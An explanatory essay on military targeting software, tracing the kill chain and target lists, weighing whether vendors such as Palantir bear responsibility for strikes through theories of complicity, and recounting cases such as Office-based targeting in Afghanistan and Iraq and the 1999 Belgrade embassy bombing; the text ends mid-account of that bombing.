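# Military targeting software and the comparison with spreadsheets: dual-use, vendors' claims and responsibility

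## Kill chains, targeting software and dual-use: the background

Armed forces use military targeting software to gather intelligence on possible targets, keep lists of them, choose weapons and pass on orders to strike. Some of it is ordinary office software, while companies build or adapt other programs for the work, as Palantir, an American data company, has done with the Maven Smart System that the Pentagon uses. Defenders of such companies sometimes compare these platforms with spreadsheets, because the customer decides what data to enter and is responsible for the result. On this view, if nobody blames a spreadsheet's maker when an officer keeps a target list in it, nobody should blame the maker of a targeting platform. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how a strike comes about, because software is now used in nearly every part of the process and does something different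 in each.

### From sighting to strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US military's manual on targeting, defines it as "selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them". Firing comes late in this process. The manual separates deliberate targeting, in which staffs plan strikes on targets they already know about, such as a bridge or a headquarters, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets identified too late to include in the plan.

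American forces follow six steps in dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is colloquially called the kill chain, a name that also appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The list grew over time. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay on the history of automated targeting, gives the Second World War version as find, fix, fight, finish. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

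In a hypothetical case, a flatbed truck carrying something long under a tarpaulin leaves a shed outside a town, in a district where the enemy moves rocket launchers.

Finding the truck starts with the commander's priorities, in which rocket launchers rank high. Intelligence staff have turned these priorities into a plan for where to point drones and satellites. The raw data at this stage are video, radar returns and perhaps an intercepted call. When an analyst notices the truck, it becomes an "emerging target", meaning a detection that deserves a closer look. The analyst can pursue it at once, hand it to the planners for another day, keep watching, or discard it. If it turns out to be an ambulance, it can go on the list of things to protect. Image-recognition software might draw a box round every vehicle in the video, so that the analyst checks forty boxes instead of watching nine hours of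 footage.

Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. This usually takes a second sensor, coordinates accurate enough to aim by, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. Staff in the air operations centre can often divert a drone for this on their own authority, though sometimes the air commander has to decide. Software might plot the video, the radar track and the intercepted call on one map and flag all three as possibly coming from the same vehicle. This match matters because the U.S. Air Force treats positive identification, which rests on observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic signals, as crucial to having a valid target.

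Tracking means keeping the truck under unbroken observation. Whoever allocates the sensors has to decide whether this truck justifies using a drone that another unit also wants. Software can carry the track from one camera to the next. If the truck goes under a bridge and two trucks come out, the crew must go back to the fix step, and possibly to the beginning.

In the fourth step, confusingly called "target", the commander or an officer with delegated authority decides whether to strike, advised by a military lawyer. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and the list of protected places. They also match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby and clear friendly aircraft out of the way. This step therefore needs data about one's own side and civilians as well as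 the enemy. Software can help with much of this work, for example by ranking the available aircraft by distance and fuel, modelling the blast and flagging a clinic two streets away.

To engage the truck, a headquarters sends the order to an aircraft's crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew needs coordinates in a format that the aircraft's systems accept, and software can convert and transmit them. Checks on the truck's identity continue until the weapon leaves the aircraft. If it becomes apparent that the truck is not a lawful target, the crew or its controllers must call off the attack.

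After an attack, analysts estimate its effects in a battle damage assessment. They use further video and crews' reports to judge first whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and later whether the target can still function. They may recommend a second strike, which a commander then orders or refuses. Software can process the reports and update the databases automatically, so a wrong assessment becomes part of the record that the next planners start from.

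The steps overlap, and a single armed drone can complete several of them within moments. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timeline of a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a residential neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. Acting on the report quickly could not make it more reliable, and American soldiers captured Hussein alive eight months later.

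### Target lists and no-strike lists

Deliberate targets enter the plan through target lists. A target list is essentially a table of people, places or objects that a force may attack, each with an identifier and a location, so it would fit naturally in a spreadsheet. In the American system, each entry also has an electronic folder containing imagery, legal notes and exact aim points.

An entry moves through several lists before anyone acts on it. Staff first develop it as a candidate. Once they have validated it, they add it to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if a limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A target nomination is a request to strike a validated target in a given period, and it normally comes from the land, sea or air headquarters within the force. Staff merge the nominations, rank them and submit the result to the overall commander for approval. Even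 then, a target may not be struck that day, because there can be more targets on the list than the available aircraft can strike.

Validation checks whether a target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law, while vetting checks whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. Vetting is optional in the 2018 manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity, arguing that vetting every target would exhaust the intelligence agencies. That argument is reasonable because analysts are scarce, but a target record that nobody vets can pass validation with its errors uncorrected.

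The no-strike list names places and things that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that it is "not a target list". Their separate instruction, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), covers how staff identify and verify protected sites, circulate the list and change an entry's status. When the 2018 manual came out, target lists and no-strike lists were kept in the same national database, the Modernized Integrated Database, so someone working from a screen would distinguish a barracks from a school by their entries.

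Those entries can be out of date. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. According to Baker, the State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's facilities database didn't show the move, and reviewers missed the error because each check relied on the one before.

### Software that advises, and software that joins things up

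The Joint Chiefs classify targeting automation as "decision support technology". A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand, while many newer ones learn patterns from data.

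The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A munition that circles over an area and dives on whatever matches a stored radar signature would qualify, but a program that ranks trucks for an officer would not, because the officer still has to approve the strike. Engineers and lawyers call that arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot carry out the action until a person has approved it.

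The distinction matters for regulation. United Nations talks, which began in 2013, deal only with lethal autonomous weapons, according to a submission from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Most of the software in this dispute therefore falls outside them. Researchers have begun to compare the two kinds of system, as SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, does for their legal aspects and risks of unintended harm. The line between them is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest, because one image-recognition model could feed either kind. Human approval also varies in how much scrutiny it involves. An officer with an hour and the original video can check a proposed target more thoroughly than one with a ranked list and half a minute, although both are in the loop. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of accepting what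 a machine proposes, among the common objections to decision support.

Many of the newer platforms are also data-integration platforms, which bring together records from separate systems. A single database holds records of a certain kind in a certain format, but the truck has left traces in several databases. It appears in the drone archive as a run of video frames, in the radar system as a track number, and in the signals database as a telephone. The shed it came from has a reference number in the facilities database, and the aircraft that might strike the truck are listed in another system. None of these records refers to the others, so without integration people look things up in one system and copy them into the next. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's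 programme to bring AI into this work. He estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Another Pentagon official put the number of separate systems at eight or nine.

An integration platform connects to each source and translates its records into a common description of vehicles, buildings, units and the relations between them. It then links records that seem to concern the same thing, so that a user who clicks on the truck sees the video, the telephone and the shed together. Users may also set rules, and Palantir advertises automatic alerts in MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues describe as drawing on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Some platforms also let the user nominate the truck, assign an aircraft or send the order from the same screen, and then record the result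 where other users will find it. A database on its own does not link records in this way, and its users usually need a separate system to act on what they find.

Combining data does not make it more accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a system that pulls in weather forecasts automatically. Its user may not know how good the forecasts are or whether a forecaster has reviewed them, and may then make a risky decision based on expired information. The same could happen with data about the shed.

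### What the law of war asks, and of whom

Three rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, recur in the cases. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to attack only the military targets. An object counts as military if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Both tests apply "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can become a lawful target when enemy troops take up position in it and may cease to be one when they leave, so the age of a record matters legally as well as technically.

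Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in a house, but no formula determines how many deaths would be excessive. Attackers must also take precautions, which include checking that the target is what it seems, reducing the danger to civilians, warning them unless the attack depends on surprise, and cancelling if the intelligence proves faulty. Defenders also have duties, such as keeping military sites away from schools and hospitals as far as feasible.

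These rules bind the parties to a conflict, meaning states and organised armed groups, and the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. They apply unchanged when those people use AI, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject make clear. Selling software to an army does not make a company a party to the war, and the rules on attacks are not written with vendors in mind. Whether other law applies to a vendor, for instance through complicity in somebody else's crime, is a separate question.

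### Dual-use, and the parties to a strike

In everyday speech, a dual-use product is one with both civilian and military uses, such as lorries, satellite navigation, cloud storage and spreadsheets. Export law defines the term more narrowly, and targeting staffs apply it to objects such as a power station that serves both an army and a town. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which would make AI about as dual-use as anything can be. They conclude that people should argue about particular systems rather than about "AI". The same advice applies to platforms. A company may sell one basic product to both hospitals and armies but add a screen for assigning aircraft to targets to the army's version, and we learn little about that screen by calling the basic product dual-use.

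Suppose the long object under the tarpaulin was a load of drainpipes. Several parties would share responsibility for the strike. The state whose forces struck the truck chose the war, the rules of engagement and the software, and it answers to other states for what its forces do. The commander set the priorities and approved the strike, or delegated the approval. The operators, from the analyst to the aircrew, accepted the identification and acted on it. Some agency owned the data, and may have still listed the shed as a rocket store years after the rockets had gone. The platform vendor designed the link between the telephone and the truck and decided how much uncertainty the screen would show. Other companies or agencies supplied the vendor with components such as cloud servers, image-recognition models and language models. For example, CSIS describes a Maven Smart System in which Palantir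 has been the integrator, a government mapping agency has produced computer-vision models, and the AI company Anthropic has supplied the language model. One party's responsibility need not reduce another's. If the vendor's software linked the wrong telephone to the truck, that would not excuse a crew who could see drainpipes on their own camera.

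## The argument that a toolmaker is not responsible for its use

The comparison between a targeting platform and a spreadsheet contains two claims. The first is that both kinds of software store, join, sort and display records. The second is that the maker is not to blame for what customers do with the software once they have it.

People often describe what software does without saying who is responsible for its use, or the reverse. beSpacific's *What Does Palantir Actually Do?*, an extract from a Wired article, quotes a former Palantir employee who called the company's Foundry platform a "super-charged filing cabinet" and another who described its business as "really extravagant plumbing with data". Neither description addresses blame. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that the company's military customers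 are responsible for how they use its platforms. He did not compare the platforms to spreadsheets. The spreadsheet comparison combines the two claims, so anyone who accepts its description of what the software does also seems to have accepted its claim about blame.

A vendor can be responsible for harm even if its software does no more than a spreadsheet. Suppose one firm sells blank spreadsheets to the public, while another fills the same program with journalists' home addresses and sells it to a gang that has been murdering journalists. The software works the same way in both cases, but only the second firm has done something terrible. Conversely, if thieves stole an elaborate targeting system and used it to carry out strikes, the company that built it would hardly be at fault. So showing that Maven does far more than a spreadsheet does not by itself show that Palantir is to blame for anything.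 NYU Stern's *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, which covers the company's work for American agencies rather than targeting in particular, accepts that integrating data is "not inherently problematic". It still holds Palantir responsible for human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for harms connected with its business.

The argument needs a further premise about tools to get from the claim that the software performs ordinary operations to the conclusion that its maker is not responsible for harm. Its defenders can argue that tools are neutral, that someone freely decides to use the tool before any harm occurs, or that other suppliers would have provided it anyway.

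### The case for the toolmaker

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 paper, "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his reasoning in order to attack it. Pitt argues that if a tool contained values in any interesting sense, one could find them by examining the tool, and one can't. A drawing of a bridge gives its height and the depth of its roadbed as numbers, and nothing in the drawing shows that the first is a moral choice and the second just a measurement. People also read different values into the same object. A university's football stadium means prestige to its president and a step towards a professional career to its players. Engineers do weigh safety against cost when they choose how to cast a concrete ceiling, but Pitt thinks it trivial to say that the ceiling embodies the result, because people weigh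 such things in every decision.

The reasoning applies easily to software. A column headed "priority" looks the same whether its rows hold patients or rocket launchers. Pitt also has a moral motive, since he suspects that people who find values in machines want something other than themselves to blame. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, says the idea of neutrality appeals to people because humans have made and used every technology so far, so there has always been someone to praise or blame.

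The argument that other people freely decide how to use the software doesn't depend on the software being neutral. After the vendor delivers it, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander can each object before a bomb is dropped. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* sets out a general version of this idea from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who calls it the Control Principle, which holds that I am accountable only for events over which I have control. A vendor does not control the commander, knows far less about the battle than the commander does, and may have no right to see the intelligence. Palantir also argues that it should defer to elected governments.

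Kutz pairs the Control Principle with an Individual Difference Principle, under which I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it happened. This principle underlies the plea that someone else would have supplied the tool, which Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the inconsequence argument. Christensen's example is from 2014, when police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Others had used the same argument to defend arming South Africa under apartheid.

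### Replies from design, foresight and replacement

One reply to Pitt is that the slogan in his title, that people kill and guns don't, does not excuse gunmakers, who are also people. Even if Pitt is right that objects are neutral, it doesn't follow that their makers are blameless.

Critics also deny the thesis. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, so that Black residents who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the history, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. A better example is the city bench with high bars between its seats, which stop homeless people from lying down whatever anyone thinks about the bench.

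Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has features that some value-laden function requires and that nothing else could reasonably justify. A button that pairs a target with an available bomber passes because it has no civilian use, while a sort function fails because people sort rows for many reasons. Miller's argument concerns physical objects, so applying the test to software stretches it somewhat. The value can also be a good one, such as the concern for civilians embodied in a warning that appears whenever an aim point lies near a hospital. The test can show what a product is for, but it does not establish fault.

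Design choices also last. Miller points out that organisations keep running old software long after the people who understood it have left. A programmer might spend one afternoon choosing a threshold for matching telephones to vehicles, and analysts who have never heard of it could be working with its results ten years later.

A supplier who can foresee harm may share responsibility for it, even when a commander freely decides to use the product. Someone who gives car keys to a plainly drunk friend shares the blame for the crash, although the friend chose to drive. How much a supplier can foresee depends on the product. Christensen observes that people buy pizzas and novels mainly for the effect on themselves, whereas weapons are "other-affecting products", which nobody would buy without expecting to injure or intimidate someone. In this respect, paper and spreadsheets are closer to pizzas,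 while a product whose main purpose is to prepare strikes is closer to a weapon.

A company can foresee a harm without intending it. Christensen notes that many arms exporters only want the money, so their plan succeeds even if rebels blow up the weapons soon after delivery. A software vendor that depends on renewals and improves its product after each operation is less detached, because its plan requires the customer to keep using the product. But many strikes are lawful, and a company that supplies the means for a lawful strike has not contributed to a wrong. It can usually foresee only a risk of unlawful strikes, and the size of that risk depends on the customer's record.

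Philosophers have tested the replacement argument on a traveller called Jim. In Bernard Williams's story, a soldier about to murder twenty villagers offers to spare nineteen if Jim kills one. Many people think Jim may accept. Victor Tadros changed the story so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager ends up no worse off, but it is "surely wrong for Jim to kill". Christensen admits that arms sellers differ from Jim, who intends the death. Even so, Tadros's case shows that the fact that someone else would do the harm anyway does not always make it permissible.

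Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have more trouble here. Jonathan Glover, whose 1975 paper is the classic treatment, discusses a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would otherwise fill it. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover accepts that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thinks people are too quick to believe that their acts make none. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, but every villager loses lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch. This reasoning applies to a vendor that was one of forty suppliers, but not to one whose rival would soon have taken the contract.

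A vendor's defence that somebody else would have supplied the software depends partly on the facts. Christensen points out that an additional supplier may push prices down, so that a bad regime can afford more. He also describes an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale will change nothing. The official still seems to have acted wrongly, because the evidence should have been checked. Christensen's main reply is that such sales often inflict "expressed harms", which add to what the victims suffer instead of replacing the harm another seller would have done. That may persuade fewer people than the point about prices. The defence is also weaker for targeting software than for paper, because a platform that took years to connect to an army's databases is much harder to replace. It is difficult for a company to use this defence if it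 tells investors that nobody else can do what it does.

### Kutz, and Lepora and Goodin, on complicity

These replies show that a toolmaker can share responsibility for a customer's wrong, but not when it does. Complicity is responsibility for knowingly or purposely contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The law has its own tests for complicity, and in moral philosophy two influential accounts differ on what it requires.

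Kutz begins with the intention of the person taking part. If you buy the wine and I buy the cheese for our picnic, each of us intends to do part of something we are doing together, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. Kutz derives from this the Complicity Principle, that I am accountable for the wrong we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz wanted the principle to cover the Allied firebombing of Dresden. Lawson (2011) explains in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* that there were so many bombers that no single crew's contribution was necessary or sufficient for the firestorm, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody aboard had anything to answer for. In Kutz (2000), *Complicitous Accountability*, participation is enough to make someone accountable in some form, but the form depends on that person's position and relation to the victims.

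In another of Kutz's examples, a company sells land mines to poor countries at war. Its vice-president for sales has to think about the mines' destructiveness to sell them. Its engineer designs control modules that also go into ordinary consumer goods, and can truthfully describe the job as making whatever the company sells. Kutz still holds the engineer accountable, though less so than the vice-president. He makes a similar argument about Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says that she only works in the lab, and Kutz answers that her work makes no sense apart from the project it serves.

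Pauer-Studer thinks this answer relies too heavily on psychology, since many people separate their jobs from their consciences without strain. She would ask instead whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given what the institution exists to do. Lawson objects that Kutz's Complicity Principle is too narrow, because it excludes drivers who know that they are adding to climate change but share no goal. *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of Kutz's book, concedes that the principle's usual basis is missing in such cases. Lawson replaces intentional participation with knowing contribution to a harmful outcome. That change matters a good deal for vendors, who can often deny sharing a customer's aim but can less often deny knowing it.

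Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also focus on knowledge. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make a person complicit, even if that person doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in the act. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), distinguishes complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, are not complicit. Complicity involves a secondary contribution that helped the wrong along, or could have. Such contributions vary in how close they were to the wrong, how often they happened and whether the contributor could reverse them.

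*What is complicity?*, a set of online notes on the book, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the person's responsibility for the contributing act, BF the badness of the main wrong, CF the size of the contribution, and SP how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1, and a vendor with no shared purpose has RF = 0.8 and BF = 0.9. Its blame is about 0.07 if its contribution is 0.1, and 0.36 if its contribution is 0.5. Nobody can measure these factors to a decimal place, but the formula shows that a vendor that dislikes what its customer does can still be to blame, in proportion to how much it helped. A vendor that shares the purpose is to blame even if its product turned out to be useless. If RF is zero, perhaps because somebody forced the vendor to supply the product,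 the vendor has no blame for complicity.

The two accounts differ on reluctant suppliers. If a hosting company learns that a customer keeps an unlawful target list on its servers, disapproves, and continues to host it, Lepora and Goodin would consider the company complicit. Kutz would do so only if the company intended to take part in the customer's project, and a contract for general hosting may not establish that intent. Lepora and Goodin seem to be right about this case, because the company's disapproval does nothing to protect the people on the list.

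### Many hands, and the responsibility gap

Political theorists speak of a problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In Lawson's example, three attackers each stab a victim, who would have survived any two of the wounds but dies from all three. Each attacker can accurately say that their own wound was not fatal. In targeting, the contributions may be innocent. The reviewers who failed to identify the Chinese embassy in Belgrade each relied on the check before theirs. *When no one is responsible* (Karimova and LeMay, 2026) argues that such failures in large organisations are often structural, even though individual leaders tend to get the blame.

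Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 for machines that learn as they operate. We normally hold people responsible for what they can predict and control. If a machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operators unable to control it, so there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Part of the responsibility then belongs to no one, unlike in the problem of many hands, where responsible people exist but it is hard to divide the responsibility among them.

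In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four parts. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain an action to those it affected, no official who can account for it to the public, or no engineer who recognises a duty to prevent it.

Having a person approve each strike does not reduce the problem of many hands. The approving officer is one more person involved, and an easy one for everybody else to blame. But it mostly closes Matthias's responsibility gap, because someone with the power to refuse has made the decision, and a spreadsheet or a fixed sorting rule was never unpredictable in the way that worried Matthias.

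The responsibility gap can partly reopen if the software proposes the decision. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that gather and display battlefield data from those that change the officer's choice by suggesting courses of action. An officer with half a minute to act on a ranked list has little real knowledge or control if the learned model behind it gives no reasons for its ranking. Responsibility for an error then moves towards whoever set the time limit and whoever bought or sold a model that could not show its reasons. The gaps in explanation and prevention that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe are harder to close with an approval step, because an officer can approve a strike without being able to explain the match behind it. A vendor that relies on the human in the loop to carry the blame has a duty to give that person enough information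 to reject the software's suggestion.

### Five questions, and five suppliers

The dispute so far suggests five questions to put to any supplier. The first, which comes from Winner and Miller, is what the product was designed for. The second is whether the supplier adapted it for this customer. A supplier that reshapes a general product around one use can no longer say that the use was one among thousands, and it has moved towards the position of Kutz's engineer. The third is what the supplier knew, which Lawson, Lepora and Goodin all make central. The fourth is what control the supplier kept. This question applies the Control Principle literally, since a supplier that can switch a product off or change how it works has some control over what follows. The fifth is how much the product contributed, where both the size of the contribution and the ease of replacing it matter.

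The case of the truck with the drainpipes can be used to test this argument. Suppose that its driver died in the strike, and that the strike was wrong because the staff had time for a five-minute check that would have exposed the mistake. Suppose also that five suppliers had a part in the work.

| Supplier | Designed for | Adapted for this customer? | Knew | Control kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
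| Paper maker | Printing and writing | No | That the army buys paper | None | Trivial |
| Spreadsheet vendor | Tables of any kind | No | That armies are among its customers | Licence terms, updates | Small |
| Consultant who built a target-list template | Target lists | Yes, column by column | The purpose, not the targets | None after delivery | Moderate |
| Vendor of a targeting product | Preparing strikes | Yes, through data links and settings | The purpose and some results | Updates, support, contract terms | Large |
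| Vendor's engineer beside the targeting staff | Same product | Yes, that week | The operation and its problems | Can change a setting or refuse | Large, and close to the strike |

The paper maker is not responsible under any of the accounts. It did not participate in the army's project in Kutz's sense, and its knowledge that armies use paper is too general to count as knowledge of a wrong.

The toolmaker's argument also works for the spreadsheet vendor, as long as the vendor has not adapted its product for military targeting and does not know that it is used for that. If officers ask the company to fix a formula that adds up expected civilian deaths, explain why they need it, and receive a patch, the vendor has adapted the product and learned what it is for, although the program still only stores, sorts and displays data.

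The consultant's template is the best evidence against judging a toolmaker's blame by the operations its software performs, because the template is itself a spreadsheet. Suppose it has columns for coordinates and weapon but none for the date when someone last confirmed the target. Stale entries would then be easier to overlook, because staff tend to fill in only the columns they are given. The consultant knew the template's purpose and designed for it. The consultant is less to blame, however, because the staff could have added the column in ten seconds and the consultant had no way to find out that they hadn't.

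The vendor of the targeting product did more, because its software linked the telephone to the truck. We may suppose that the screen showed the link as a firm line even though the program had scored it as little better than a guess. The company could have tested how officers read that line and changed the display in an update. The rows are ordered by how much each supplier has to answer for, but blame also depends on how well a supplier meets that responsibility. A vendor that displayed the doubt clearly, trained the staff and pressed them to check matches might deserve less blame than a careless consultant.

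The last case is the engineer, who lowers the threshold for a match on the evening before the strike because the staff complain that the system is missing launchers. She knows that this will produce more false matches as well as more true ones, and she can see the people who will act on them. She could use Miriam's defence and say that she only tunes the software, but it is weaker here because she is in the room. She is still a secondary contributor while the staff choose the targets. If she starts recommending trucks herself, she is close to being one of Lepora and Goodin's co-principals, whoever pays her salary. Her employer is separately responsible for sending her and for what it told her to do when a customer wants speed over accuracy.

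One company can appear in several rows because it may sell a general product to the public, build a targeting version for an army and send engineers to run it. A good argument that the company is not responsible for how customers use the general product does not also apply to the work of its engineers.

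## Excel and PowerPoint in American targeting before Palantir

Microsoft is a real counterpart to the spreadsheet vendor in that table. For years before they had Palantir's software, American forces kept lists of targets in Excel and made the case for striking or raiding them in PowerPoint. "We've killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine," an Army artillery officer says in Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, the programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence and targeting. The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*, a review of the book, calls this one of its best lines. The officer gives no figures, but there is good evidence that office software was part of the kill chain.

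### Cukor's tables and diagrams

A few months after the attacks of September 2001, American forces moved to seize the airport at Kandahar in southern Afghanistan. Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who would later run Project Maven, had a computer there with Microsoft Office and some of the military's own software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the names of al-Qaeda targets went into Excel tables, while PowerPoint diagrams showed the connections between people. Kraus adds that these systems weren't very helpful.

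A name in an Excel table has no link to the same name on a PowerPoint slide. If an analyst learns that the man has moved to another village, someone has to correct the table, the slide and every copy that colleagues have saved, and the next analyst may not know which version is current. Units also went home without passing on what they knew. In an interview on techyes (2026), Manson mentions the idea that the United States fought the Afghan war forty times over, six months at a time, because each rotation of troops started afresh. Excel was only part of that problem, since a departing unit can hand over a spreadsheet if told to.

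Cukor's low opinion of these tools calls for some caution. He later championed the software that replaced them, and Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, describes first meeting him in mid-2024, more than twenty years after Kandahar. But a researcher who served in Iraq recorded much the same problems in more detail.

### Target packages in western Iraq

*Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar province, where Lindsay served as a naval reservist in 2007 and 2008. Over six months the force carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners. It used drones only for surveillance, and combat was rare by then, so the study is more about how office software affects the choice of targets than about how it helps to kill them.

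The task force's server held over a million files and gained an average of 526 a day, half of them duplicates. Staff used PowerPoint as a drawing program and a makeshift database, and Excel to track flights, missions, targets and supplies. Officers who ran informants emailed their reports as Word documents because the official filing system was cumbersome.

Information about a suspect lost detail at each step on its way to a commander. Staff who handled intercepted calls removed details to protect the source, and might disguise an intercept as an agent's report. Informants' claims could be extremely vague. Lindsay gives the example of a report that a man with a moustache and a traditional robe was a terrorist, a description that would fit almost any man in Iraq. Analysts then drew diagrams of insurgent networks, in which a line labelled "associated" could turn a delivery boy into a suspect.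 One analyst entered sheep in the "person" category because a shepherd was using them to smuggle weapons. Anyone who inherited the diagram would not have known what the entry meant, though the analyst presumably did.

All this went into a target intelligence package, a set of PowerPoint slides that described the suspect and supported the request for a raid. Once a person had a package, Lindsay writes, the target "became a black box". A commander could read the conclusion on the slide but had no easy way to tell whether three reports came from three sources or from one, or how sure the first analyst had been.

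The longer a hunt went on, the harder it became to question. Hours of surveillance and a growing pile of files made the target seem important, even if none of the new material bore on whether he was an insurgent. Junior staff tended to keep their doubts to themselves, partly because producing targets let them share in the hunt. Raiding units usually submitted their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to object. If headquarters complained about weak intelligence, a unit could reply that the raid would be good training for its Iraqi partners. The commander was more likely to refuse a raid because it endangered Americans than because the evidence was poor.

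Staff recorded each raid in a spreadsheet called the mission tracker. They had built it to follow a raid's progress, and it did that well enough. But it had no field for the target's name and held little about results, so nobody could sort it to find out how often the force caught its target. As with the consultant's template, anyone could have added a column for names. Lindsay notes that the people at the top of the target list when he arrived were still there when he left.

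Lindsay argues that technology enabled and amplified the problem but did not create it. The task force consisted largely of Navy SEALs and their support staff, and the SEALs preferred raids to negotiating with tribal leaders. They could arrange Office files however they liked, so they arranged them to produce raids. The people mattered at least as much as the software. One of the task force's lawyers looked for reasons to refuse missions and her successor looked for ways to approve them, although both worked with the same slides. Lindsay also admits he was biased, since his job was to promote the alternatives to raiding. His study covers a single unit, and he had no similar unit with better software to compare it with.

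### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The fullest accounts of how American aircraft came to bomb the Chinese embassy in May 1999 are from the American government. Under Secretary of State Pickering gave one to Chinese officials (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999), and CIA Director Tenet gave another to Congress a month later (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). China did not believe the bombing was a mistake and called Pickering's explanation "unconvincing" (CBS News, *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*). The American account of the error is as follows.

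In March 1999 CIA officers proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav directorate that bought supplies for the military. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer tried to find the building on three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none of them marked it. The 1997 map, which the American government had produced, still showed the Chinese embassy at its former location in Old Belgrade and an unnamed building on the embassy's new site.

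The officer then estimated the position from house numbers. He or she drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, whose addresses were known, and assumed that the numbering matched from one street to the next. Soldiers learn such methods to work out roughly where something is. In this part of Belgrade the numbering did not match, and the estimate fell on the embassy, which was on a side street. The directorate was about 300 metres away, according to both officials, though *Kill Chain*, Baker's essay, gives the distance as 440 metres.

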